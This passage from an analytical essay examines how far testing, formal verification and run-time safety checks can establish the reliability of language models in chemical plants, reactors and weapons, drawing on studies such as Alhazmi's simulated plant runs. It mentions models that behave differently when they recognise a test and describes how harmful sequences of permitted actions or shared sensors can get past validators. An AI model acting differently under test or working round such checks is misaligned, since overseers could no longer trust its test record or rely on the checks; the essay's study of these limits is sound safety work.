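The amounts of testing in the table come from a short calculation. Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the result of one trial does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures want to know how large p could be before such a clean run would be surprising. For 95 per cent confidence, they find the value of p that would give a clean run only a 5 per cent chance:

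(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, n demands without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 failure-free demands, 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure raises the 95 per cent bound to about 4.7/n, so testers would need about 4,700 trials to support a limit of 1 in 1,000.

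The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that passes 300 trials might fail only once in a million, but the trials don't show that. They are much better for detecting a bad model, because one that fails 1 time in 100 has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 trials.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports that a language model kept a simulated chemical plant within its limits in all 39 runs. If the runs had been independent draws from real operation, the upper bound on the model's failure probability would be about 7.4 per cent, which is below the SIL 1 limit but well above the SIL 2 limit.

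Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios with three patterns of measurement noise, so the 39 runs were not independent. If changing the noise rarely changes the outcome, the experiment is closer to 13 trials than to 39, and the bound rises to about 21 per cent. Even that figure assumes that the 13 scenarios are a random sample of what happens in a plant, but Alhazmi chose them to compare the model with other controllers.

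More runs would not cost much. Alhazmi's main model cost $2.32 per run, so 30,000 runs would cost about $70,000. It would be much harder to find 30,000 different situations like those that will arise in a real plant.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some functions need far more testing than anyone could carry out. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives one failure in a billion flight hours as a typical requirement for aircraft flight control. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure to support that figure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

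Two papers from 1993 are the usual sources of this argument. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight system that may fail on only one 10-hour flight in a billion. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Testers could expect to wait 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

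Simulation can help if the system receives inputs rarely. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.1 million years of testing for a system that gets ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that gets a single input a month. Simulation could therefore suit a language model that operators would consult only occasionally. However, testers also have to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than producing the answer.

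Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement may not save time. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. After developers removed the first fault from one program, it failed on 98 per cent of inputs, and after they removed six, it failed on fewer than one in 1,000. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement once they had removed 23 faults. But the last of those faults would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years, by coincidence the same figure as before.

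Real software contains very rare faults. Littlewood describes IBM data on nine large products, in which about a third of the faults would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a clean record says about the future. Suppose an assessor knows only that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and began with no reason to think one failure rate more likely than another. The chance that the system survives another t hours is then

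P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

After one year without a failure, the system has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a second year and about a 9 per cent chance of surviving ten more. An assessor with other evidence could be more confident, but would have to justify that confidence.

Another shortcut is to have several teams write the same program independently and let the versions vote. If each version failed once in 1,000 demands, and the failures were independent, two would fail together only once in a million. But experiments have shown that versions fail together more often than independence would predict, because designers make similar mistakes and some inputs are difficult for everybody. Littlewood accepts that several versions bring some improvement, but nobody can say how much without the same infeasible amount of testing. Two language models that check each other's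 answers would raise the same problem, particularly if they had learned from much of the same text.

These results limit what anyone can show about a system's reliability before it enters service, not how reliable it can be. Littlewood points out that some civil aircraft have since proved as safe as their makers claimed, although equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. A language model might also be more reliable than its tests could show, but the people relying on it would not know that.

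Less demanding claims are easier to test. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that engineers who follow a standard without measuring reliability where they could may miss chances to reduce risk.

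### The figure for Sizewell B

British engineers faced this problem at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down when conditions become dangerous, relied on about 100,000 lines of code. The system was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000.

Littlewood recounts that the assessors had evidence of how the developers had produced the software, results from extensive testing, and the largest code analysis of its kind yet attempted. But some of the more complex parts of the code could not be analysed, and the tests did not represent the demands the system would face in operation. The experts agreed that this evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, ten times weaker than the requirement. A re-examination of the wider plant then found that this figure was good enough.

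After the plant was licensed, engineers ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the number that must be completed without failure to give 99 per cent confidence in the original figure.

Sizewell B also had a much simpler, hard-wired backup. Littlewood suggests using a backup of this kind to justify a figure that testing alone could not reach. He does not assume that the two systems fail independently. He assumes only that the backup may be simple enough to contain no design faults at all, and that its having a fault is unrelated to failures of the primary system. Then, at worst,

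P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(backup has a fault)

If the primary fails once in 10,000 demands, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup has a design fault, the two fail together at most once in a million demands. Testing that rate directly would take three million demands. If a language model were the primary, the argument would still need a failure rate for it, and most of the confidence would come from the backup.

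### Testing a system that has learned from data

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the rule of three works only if future inputs follow the same distribution as those in the test, and that a similar distribution is not good enough. Some software, for example, has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination may be absent from years of operating records. If it occasionally arises in a new plant, the software will fail there despite a perfect history.

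Ladkin and Littlewood also describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. If developers can be wrong about how their own ordinary programs behave, they are likely to be wrong more often about a network whose behaviour comes from data.

Distribution shift can make a test badly misleading. Suppose a classifier mislabels one vehicle in 10,000 in clear weather and one in 10 in snow. If snow appears in one test picture in 1,000, the error rate in the test is about one in 5,000. In a winter campaign, with snow in a fifth of the pictures, it rises to about one in 50. A model can also come to depend on such conditions. The National Academies report describes a system trained to tell bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear.

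Testing more copies of the same model does not necessarily test it under more conditions. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left traffic signals dark, and a number of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended its service for the day. A thousand cars driving in normal traffic for a year build up millions of hours of evidence, but those hours may provide no evidence of how the cars would behave in a power cut, which affects many of them at the same time.

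Adversaries pose a different problem because they choose inputs deliberately. If one paint pattern in a million makes a classifier mistake a launcher for a bus, random testing will probably miss it, but an enemy needs to find it only once. The National Academies report that stickers and similar changes to real objects have fooled vision systems. On an established benchmark of resistance to such attacks, researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70 per cent.

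Updates also void earlier evidence. Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after every fix, since the fix may have introduced a worse fault than the one it removed. A plant that consults a model ten times a day would need 300 days to collect 3,000 demands, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model. Changing the model's instructions or the documents it searches could also change its answers, so the plant would have to freeze those too.

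A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so even a long run of passed tests may be weak evidence of how it will behave in service.

Truthfulness is especially hard to test because testers must detect every failure, which is another of Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions. If they notice only half of a model's false reports, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support an upper limit of 1 in 500 on the rate of false reports, instead of 1 in 1,000. A plant simulator solves this problem for valves, because testers can check each report against the valve's simulated state. To test targeting, they would need thousands of buildings whose use is known and which resemble those in a future war.

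### Proving that a network obeys a rule

Formal verification tries to prove how a network behaves over a whole range of inputs, instead of testing a sample of them. Someone first writes a property, an exact statement of what the output must be for every input in the range. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the network satisfies the property or to find an input that violates it.

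Suppose a tiny network sets the flow of emergency water, y, as a share of full flow, from an instrument reading x between 0 and 1:

h = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = 1 − h

The property to prove is that y never falls below 0.4, and there are only two cases. If x is 0.5 or less, h is 0 and y is 1. If x is more than 0.5, y is 1.5 − x, which is never less than 0.5. These two checks cover infinitely many readings, which testing could not do.

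Reluplex, a verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, applies this idea to larger networks. They tried it on a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, that used 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance between two aircraft and their directions and speeds. It scores five possible recommendations: a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn, a strong right turn, or no action because there is no conflict.

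One property covers an aircraft that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about three degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the drone, with both aircraft moving fast. For every input that fits this description, the network's preferred advice must not be "no conflict".

Each network has 300 units like h in the example, each with two cases, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It treats the network as a set of linear equations and inequalities, and splits a unit into its two cases only when it can't settle the question without doing so. Reluplex proved the head-on property for every network Katz and colleagues tested for it. For another property it found an input that made a network give the wrong advice, and some other checks ran out of time.

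A proof covers only the property that somebody specified. It also assumes that the inputs are correct, so if a sensor misreports the distance, the network can obey its rule while the drone flies into the other aircraft. Engineers could have proved that the valve lamp at Three Mile Island correctly followed the signal wired into it. Littlewood makes the same criticism of proofs for ordinary software, which do not prevent failures if the specification is wrong.

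Verifiers have improved since Reluplex, but the National Academies judge that verification is still orders of magnitude behind the best vision models. They note that researchers had benchmarked the leading approach in the 2023 verification competition on small sets of simple images. Even some small networks are too hard to verify, because the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of cases the verifier has to split. Most of this work also proves only that small changes to an image won't change its label. A change in the weather alters an image in ways that are much harder to specify.

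### Why the proofs do not extend to language models

Size is one obstacle. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 adjustable numbers, and Llama 3.3 70B, which was used in several of the lie-detector experiments, has about five million times as many. The National Academies conclude that it isn't feasible to scale existing methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include language models.

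A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. The head-on rule is easy to state because distance and speed are numbers in the network's input and the advice is one of five outputs. "The model never says that an open valve is closed" is harder to state in a form a verifier can use, because nobody has an exact definition of every piece of text that means the valve is closed. A ban on the word "closed" would block the true sentence "the valve has not closed" and allow the false sentence "the valve has seated".

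Engineers could avoid the wording problem by making the model choose from "open", "closed" and "unknown". The property to be proved must still refer to the valve itself, but the model's input contains only reports about the valve, so a proof could at best show that the answer follows from those reports under a stated rule. That would address part of the demand for honesty, but the answer would be correct only if the reports were. If engineers could write the complete rule, they could program it directly and would not need a language model for that decision.

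Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey a way to do without a definition of truth. In this arrangement, the model chooses a setting for an ordinary controller, such as a target flow, and a false belief matters only as far as it makes that setting wrong. If δ is the difference between the model's choice and the ideal one, engineers assume that

P(|δ| > ε) ≤ β(ε)

which means that errors larger than ε have a probability of at most β(ε). If the controller can tolerate errors up to ε, engineers can then calculate how far the plant may stray. Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem. They say that earlier surveys in separate fields all point to the same missing piece, a bound on the language model's error and a proof of stability built on that bound.

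Somebody would still have to establish β. If errors larger than ε must occur in fewer than one decision in 10,000, the rule of three requires 30,000 decisions without such an error, under conditions that match those in service. The proof would therefore depend on the kind of testing it was supposed to replace. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues had already concluded that existing work could not achieve provable guarantees for systems with learned parts (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, 2023).

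### The National Academies' findings

The National Academies report reviews machine learning in physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids. It finds that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they cannot guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions and rely on statistical assumptions that give little weight to rare events.

According to the National Academies, the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, is 97 per cent, while a common safety target is one error in a billion. They say existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

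The comparison is rough because ImageNet counts errors per photograph, while safety targets usually count failures per hour or per demand. A car's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, so one mistake need not cause a crash, but the mistakes may occur together if the pedestrian is wearing something unusual. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case.

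The committee traces much of the problem to specification. An ordinary component has a written description of what it should do, but a learned component's specification is a set of training examples, which can never cover every possible input. A separate detector can warn that an input is unfamiliar, but engineers can test the detector only on unfamiliar inputs they have already thought of. The committee found that nobody can check before deployment whether those test inputs represent the unfamiliar inputs that will occur in use.

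The committee describes dealing with rare conditions by dividing a system's work into scenarios and setting an accuracy target for each. A separate team would collect the data for the final checks. Setting separate targets stops good results in easy conditions from hiding bad results in dangerous ones, but it multiplies the testing. With 50 scenarios and a limit of one failure in 1,000 for each, the rule of three requires 150,000 failure-free trials in total.

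The committee wants engineers to design the whole system to meet the reliability target even though the learned model cannot, for example by adding radar that works when a camera fails. It also calls for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with safety engineering, and for new standards, regulations and testing methods. It does not conclude that engineers should keep learned models out of safety-critical systems.

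The committee believes foundation models have great potential but currently fall short of safety standards. Its report covers knowledge up to the end of 2024 and did not focus on chatbots, so it is a weak guide to how often a language model in 2026 makes mistakes. Its points about specifications and unfamiliar inputs are less dated, because higher scores do not resolve those problems. Writing in March 2026 for the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, Carchidi argues that language models' benchmark scores have continued to rise without matching gains in reliability or guarantees. He wants the US government to invest $1.5 billion over five years in systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules.

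### Comparing test results with service records

Comparing predictions based on tests of language models with later results is a good way to check whether the tests can be trusted. Littlewood says that such predictions have proved accurate in later operation for some conventional software. Plants could make the same comparison with a language model in an advisory role where other instruments soon show whether its answers were right. Testers would publish an upper bound on the model's rate of false reports, the plants would keep that version unchanged, and operators would log every answer and what the instruments later showed.

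Checking a bound of 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of answers in testing and thousands more in service, so several plants would have to pool their records. If the bounds held for several models in plants that had supplied none of the test cases, that would provide some of the science of testing that Cummings demands. If the rate of false reports repeatedly exceeded the bounds, a clean test would not justify giving a model a more dangerous job.

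Testers would need to count emergencies separately. To support a limit of 1 false report in 1,000 accidents, they would need to simulate about 3,000 different accidents with no false reports. They would also have to compare the simulator with records of real accidents, and there are few of those.

Military testers have less chance to check their predictions before those predictions matter. Elbaum and Panter would rely on peacetime evidence, which exercises could strengthen if an opposing team had months to study the model and try to deceive it. A model that failed would be unfit for use. If it passed, commanders would know it had withstood that team's tricks, but they could not estimate the probability that it would withstand a real enemy's.

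## Can engineered limits make the model's truthfulness less important?

Engineered limits can stop many of a model's harmful actions in an industrial plant, even when nobody can tell whether its reasons are true. They work only if the sensors and calculations behind them are right, and they protect people less in war, where the worst mistakes are about who or what is in the target. The most detailed evidence comes from Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant, where language models got through 153 of 156 runs without a shutdown. In the other three runs, a series of permitted actions shut the plant down.

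### The layers of plant control

The lowest layer of control in most plants consists of feedback loops. Each loop measures a quantity such as pressure, compares it with a set point, and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference. Supervisory control determines the set points, for example to get more product from the same ingredients. Interlocks, which are separate from both, shut down ("trip") the equipment when it crosses a hard limit.

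Engineers design the loops and supervisory layer for normal operation. Alhazmi explains that when a fault takes the plant outside that range, the only automatic responses left are alarms and, as a last resort, a trip. Operators have to find the cause and decide what to do. Tripping the plant at every fault would be a poor substitute, because it stops production and because process accidents are concentrated in shutdowns and start-ups. The language model is proposed for the work between the alarm and the trip.

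Language models are too slow for the lowest layer of control. Du and Chan put the models' response times at seconds to minutes, while feedback loops may have to react within milliseconds. They find that guarantees weaken as the model's job moves closer to the fast loop, from interpreting logs to issuing commands. In their scheme, the loop keeps its last setting if the model fails to respond, which is safe only while that setting still suits the plant.

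### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture long before language models, as a way to use controllers they did not trust. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier, and *S3A* (2012) sums it up as "using simplicity to control complexity". A complex controller that nobody has fully verified runs the plant in normal conditions. When the plant gets too close to danger, a certified decision module hands control to a safety controller that is simple enough for engineers to certify in advance.

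Suppose a tank must always hold at least 4 metres of water. The complex controller can lower the level by up to half a metre a minute. The safety controller needs two minutes to open a refill valve, and the level may keep falling at the same rate until it does. The decision module checks the level once a minute. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a suitable test, which is whether the plant would stay within its limits if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller then took over. The water could fall half a metre before the next check and another metre during the takeover, so the complex controller may continue only if the level is at least

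4 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 metres

The test does not depend on why the complex controller requests less water. Even if a language model in that role were wrong about everything in the plant, the tank would still hold 4 metres of water.

A safety filter corrects the command instead of switching controllers. Du and Chan describe a kind that uses a safety margin h, which for the tank is the water level minus 4 metres. The filter makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies

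rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α sets how quickly the plant may approach its limit. With α at 0.1 per minute, the level may fall by 0.6 metres a minute when the tank holds 10 metres, but by only 0.1 when it holds 5. At 4 metres it may not fall at all. If a model asks for a fall of half a metre a minute when the tank holds 5 metres, the filter reduces it to a tenth of a metre.

Such methods are called run-time assurance. They check a system while it operates instead of proving everything beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The complex controller in such a system can be a neural network or a human pilot. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and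 colleagues, 2021) showed that engineers don't have to prove the backup safe in advance either, if software checks it during operation. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16s that provably avoided collisions, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, a Simplex system is safe only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly. The design in *S3A* puts both on a separate processor to protect the plant from malware in the complex controller. The measurements must also be right. If the tank's gauge reads 2 metres too high, the decision module will still let the complex controller continue when the true level is 3.5 metres.

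Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a Simplex layer for vehicles, drones and robots that use language models and similar systems. They would let the model help interpret a scene or draft a plan, but not control the machine directly, and they would check its output independently wherever a correct output can be defined.

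### Language models in a simulated chemical plant

Alhazmi tested language models on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers widely use to compare controllers. The process is unstable without control, and interlocks shut it down if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kilopascals or 175°C, or if any of three vessels becomes too full or too empty.

The language model worked above the feedback loops and could not move a valve directly. Software called it when an alarm sounded and at regular checks, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. Each time, the model read a summary of the plant, including how far each quantity was from its limit and how soon it might reach it. The model could try an action in a simulator before choosing an action and one of 12 diagnoses. It could change a set point, switch on a protective control that engineers had already designed, run an approved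 procedure such as a 25 per cent cut in production, do nothing, or order a shutdown.

A validator checked every proposal against fixed limits on the size and frequency of changes. For changes to set points or protective controls, it also simulated the next six hours twice, with and without the action. It rejected the action in any of three cases:

- The action would cause a trip that would not happen otherwise.
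- The action would bring a trip forward by more than six minutes.
- The action would cut too far into the safety margin for pressure or temperature.

The model could revise a rejected proposal once.

Alhazmi ran each of 13 scenarios with three patterns of measurement noise, making 39 runs for each controller. In five scenarios, the right response was to do nothing. In another five, a disturbance would trip the plant under basic control, and in the last three, the plant had to change its product in a way that basic control could not manage. Basic control had two protective features switched off, one that corrects the mixture of ingredients and one that cuts production near a limit. A reference controller had both switched on. The diagnosis counts in the table are calculated from the shares he reports.

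| Controller | Runs within limits, of 39 | Runs with the right cause named at least once | Proposals rejected by fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | – | – |
| Reference controller | 39 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 33 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 32 | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 30 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 29 | 13 |

Basic control tripped in all 15 dangerous runs. Sonnet 5 at high effort kept the plant within its limits and named the true cause in all 15. The scoring was generous, because a model got credit for naming the true cause at any point in a run, even if it later gave a different one. Sonnet 5's final diagnoses were right less often. A simple rule table that responded to alarms without diagnosing anything kept the plant just as safe, but its output matched the true cause in only two of the 15 runs.

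These results are better evidence for engineered limits than for truthful models. In 10 of its 39 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash never named the right cause, but the plant stayed within its limits every time. However, every fault in Alhazmi's benchmark had a remedy that engineers had already built, so a controller could do well by switching it on without understanding the fault. Alhazmi acknowledges that faults without a ready-made remedy would be a harder test.

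The model's performance also depended on what engineers put in the summary. At first the summary listed the product's target and measured composition, but not the difference between them. In one scenario Sonnet 5 took no action in any of the three runs, and the product ended 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, the model corrected the product in all nine runs of this type.

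### The three runs that tripped

Sonnet 5 at low reasoning effort caused one trip. The mixture of ingredients had gone wrong while the plant was running at a high rate, but the model diagnosed a sticking valve. It switched on the control that cuts production near a limit and adjusted set points repeatedly. The mixture stayed wrong, the stripper filled up, and the interlock stopped the plant after 11.6 hours. With the same disturbance and noise, Sonnet 5 at high effort found the true cause. It switched on the control that corrects the mixture, and cut production in stages to keep the vessels from overfilling while the correction took effect. One pair of runs can't show how much reasoning effort matters in general.

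GLM-5.2 caused a trip when it should have done nothing. The feed composition was varying at random, which basic control could handle. Reactor pressure was normal and nothing was near a limit, but the model diagnosed several faults at once. It switched on both protective controls, cut production and moved set points. These actions upset the vessel levels, and the stripper drained until the interlock stopped the plant after 16.5 hours.

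In its other failure, GLM-5.2 began with the right diagnosis and remedy, then switched to a wrong diagnosis, that the plant was losing a feed. Its corrections for the supposed loss filled the stripper to the interlock's limit.

Across the four model configurations, nothing needed doing in 60 runs, but the model intervened in 42 of them. Only one of those runs ended in a trip. That is reassuring about this simulated plant, where small adjustments rarely did harm, but a control that tolerates needless actions in one plant might not in another.

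### What the validator contributed

Alhazmi repeated the 39 runs of his best configuration without the six-hour simulation, and again without any validator. The plant stayed within its limits in every run. In the original runs, the simulation had never rejected a proposal, and the fixed limits had rejected three that were at or slightly beyond them. Without the validator, the model's original proposals went ahead and did no damage.

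He takes this as evidence that the good decisions were the model's own and that the validator is an independent layer of protection. The first conclusion follows, at least for Sonnet 5 at high effort. The experiment gives little support to the second, because the validator had nothing harmful to stop. GLM-5.2 would have been a better test, since the fixed limits rejected 27 of its proposals, but he did not repeat its runs without the validator. In the three runs that tripped, every action that went ahead had passed the checks.

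The restricted list of actions stayed in place throughout, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if the models could have moved valves. The restriction may have done more for safety than the validator.

The interlock stopped the plant in all three failed runs. But it acted on the plant's true state, whereas a real interlock relies on sensor readings, so a false reading like the one from the lamp at Three Mile Island could not have misled it. The models never had to deal with such a reading, because Alhazmi added no sensor or actuator faults.

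Alhazmi sets out other limits. All the runs took place in simulation, on one process, and he did not compare the models with human operators. He does not claim that the system meets a safety integrity level, and 39 runs are too few to support a strict one. Sonnet 5 also ran the plant cautiously. In the dangerous runs it used about 19 per cent less of one feed than the reference controller, and an owner would lose production as a result. Alhazmi works for SABIC, a Saudi chemical manufacturer that could benefit from automating its plants, though he declares no competing interests or funding. He has published the code and the benchmark, so others can check the work.

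### Language models for nuclear reactors

A reactor's control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them in lowers its power. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to write commands for two groups of rods. Given the current and target power, the model wrote six numbers that set the final position, starting time and speed of each group. A reactor simulator then carried out the command and calculated the resulting power.

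Lee and colleagues trained the model only on simulated examples. In 2,000 new simulated runs, a version trained on 1,000 examples came within 5 per cent of the target power 36.9 per cent of the time. A version trained on 100,000 examples did so 97.4 per cent of the time, with an average error of 0.61 per cent. The figure for a simple controller with settings for six kinds of power change was 75.8 per cent, though the researchers say that this controller did not represent the best conventional control.

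In a reactor, rare errors matter more than the average error. The model succeeded in only 23 of the 75 runs in which it moved both groups of rods at once. The paper reports a worst error of under 2 per cent, but this conflicts with its own finding that 53 of the 2,000 runs missed the target by more than 5 per cent. Another version, trained on two starting positions for the rods, came within 5 per cent of the target 99.6 per cent of the time from one position but only 90.3 per cent from the other, where its largest error was 21.2 per cent.

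Lee and colleagues say their results do not show the model is safe to deploy. Each run was a single command with no chance to correct it, and none included a faulty sensor or a damaged rod mechanism. They suggest using the model to propose several commands, which operators could try in a simulator before choosing one. This check would have caught every miss in the experiment, where a simulator stood in for the reactor, but in a real plant it would catch only the errors that the simulator predicted correctly.

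*Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that works under an operator and helps with various tasks in a reactor simulator. Han, Yu and Kim (2025), at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, go further towards automatic control, also in simulation. Their paper, *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection*, proposes an agent that detects faults in a small reactor and acts to limit them.

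Engineers can check an assistant's commands with a validator, but advice is harder to check. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a system that lets an operator ask ChatGPT whether it is safe to raise the reactor's power. The software adds current readings to the question, and ChatGPT chooses which analysis to run and writes an answer. If ChatGPT wrongly answers "yes", a validator has no command to check until the operator acts on that answer. A limit on power might then stop the increase, but if the limit does not cover the danger, only the operator's own knowledge can prevent the mistake. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, says that the difficulty of tracing a model's reasoning has largely kept AI in nuclear facilities to roles that do not affect safety.

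### How a harmful action can pass the checks

A validator checks an action against its own model of the plant. Alhazmi's validator had to predict the plant's behaviour without access to the real disturbance, so it could approve actions that later contributed to a trip. The tank's 5.5-metre rule has the same weakness, because it assumes that the water never falls faster than half a metre a minute. If a pipe breaks and the level falls at 2 metres a minute, it can drop from 5.5 metres to 4 in 45 seconds, before the next check.

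At Three Mile Island, a validator that relied on the indicator lamp would have simulated the reactor with its relief valve closed, although the valve was stuck open, and might have approved the cut in emergency cooling water.

A shared simulation can cause the same problem as a shared sensor. In Alhazmi's design, the model tests its actions in the same simulation that the validator uses to judge them, so an error in the simulation can affect both. Engineers could reduce this risk by giving the validator a different simulation of the plant and separate sensors.

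Harm can also build up from steps that are each permitted. If a rule allows a cut of up to 10 per cent at a time, five cuts in a row reduce the flow by 41 per cent. Alhazmi's validator compared each action only with doing nothing from that moment on, and only over the next six hours. Two of the trips came after 11.6 and 16.5 hours. Its six-minute rule would allow 12 actions that each bring a predicted trip forward by five minutes, an hour in all. Alhazmi suggests checking the whole course of events instead of one action at a time.

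The Simplex test handles gradual harm better because each check determines whether the backup could still rescue the plant. However slowly the tank's level falls, the decision module takes over at 5.5 metres. This approach requires a working backup. Adding water can rescue a low tank, but shutting down a reactor is not enough to rescue it, as at Three Mile Island.

A permitted action can also rest on a false diagnosis. The validator let Sonnet 5 adjust set points for a sticking valve because the adjustments were within limits, but it could not check whether the valve was sticking. Even if the limits protect the equipment, the diagnosis may go into the log and mislead people. Technicians could then take apart a good valve while the real fault remained, and the next shift could start with a false account of the plant.

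Du and Chan's mathematical template, which treats a false output as a disturbance of limited size, has a similar gap. It works for a set point 3 per cent too high, but a model that takes an open relief valve to be closed can do the opposite of what is needed, and the error may be as large as the permitted range allows. Du and Chan note that language models lack the smooth, bounded behaviour that analyses of other learned controllers rely on. Engineers can therefore rely on the error being limited only if they narrow the range themselves, and a narrow range may exclude the large, fast response that an emergency needs.

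### What carries over to weapons

Armed forces already limit area, time and target type for autonomous weapons, but a simple device can enforce some of these limits more easily than others. A clock can end a search after 20 minutes. A navigation system can stop a weapon at the edge of a permitted area, although an enemy can jam it or feed it false signals. Neither device relies on information from the model, but a limit on target type usually depends on the model's own identification of the object.

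A model might wrongly label a building with families inside as a command post. If the building is in the permitted area, the time is within the permitted hours, and command posts are approved targets, all three checks pass and the limits do not protect the families.

The limits on area and time can still save lives. If a model mislabels one building in 100, it will mislabel about five when it searches an area with 500 buildings. If commanders reduce the area to 50 buildings, it will mislabel an average of one building every two searches. Each label is as unreliable as before, but the model has fewer chances to make a deadly mistake. The gain would be much smaller if commanders picked the 50 buildings where civilians are hardest to tell apart from fighters.

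In a chemical plant, a validator can simulate what an action will do because engineers can write equations for the equipment. Military planners can similarly calculate where a bomb will land and how far its blast will reach, but no simulator can work out from these calculations who is in the building. Zheng and colleagues make the related point that when a machine operates in open surroundings, perception alone cannot remove the uncertainty about what an object is. They want the perception software to pass on its evidence and its uncertainty, and to report "unknown" in conditions it cannot handle.

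A weapon could hold fire whenever its model outputs "unknown", but that would not help if the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence. A second learned system could look for civilians, but it would lack the main advantage of a Simplex backup, which is that engineers can verify the backup.

The same aircraft can therefore be much better protected against one kind of mistake than another. Auto GCAS can pull it up before it hits a hill because software can compare its position with the ground, but no comparable system can alert the pilot or the model that a supposed command post is really a block of flats.

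### What would settle the question

The most direct experiment would put a deliberately untruthful model in charge of Alhazmi's plant. Its developers would train it to make false diagnoses and to look for harmful sequences of permitted actions. Other runs would include stuck valves and false readings, and the interlock would rely on sensors, as a real one does. The experimenters would compare two validators, one that shared the model's sensors and simulator and one that had its own.

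Engineers would count how many harmful plans got past the validator, and how many of those also got past the interlock. If the checks stopped all of 300 varied harmful plans, the rule of three would support an upper limit of one in 100 on the rate at which plans of that kind get through. Engineers would also need to record how often the checks blocked useful actions. If the plant stayed safe and productive whatever the model believed, they could reasonably use such a model there without first proving it was truthful. If harmful plans got through mainly when a sensor was wrong, the engineers would need either better sensors or a model they could trust to report the fault.

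To test a weapon's limits on area, time and target type, experimenters could build a range with buildings whose occupants they knew, and have an opposing team disguise some of the buildings. They would record every building the model wrongly identified as a target, then count how many of those the limits would have kept it from attacking. They would also have to repeat the test with different areas, since a chosen area could make the limits look more effective than they were. If the limits failed to prevent most of the mistaken attacks, commanders would still depend on the model, or on the person supervising it, to recognise that families lived in a building.

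## Do human supervisors catch false outputs, and do they err less themselves?

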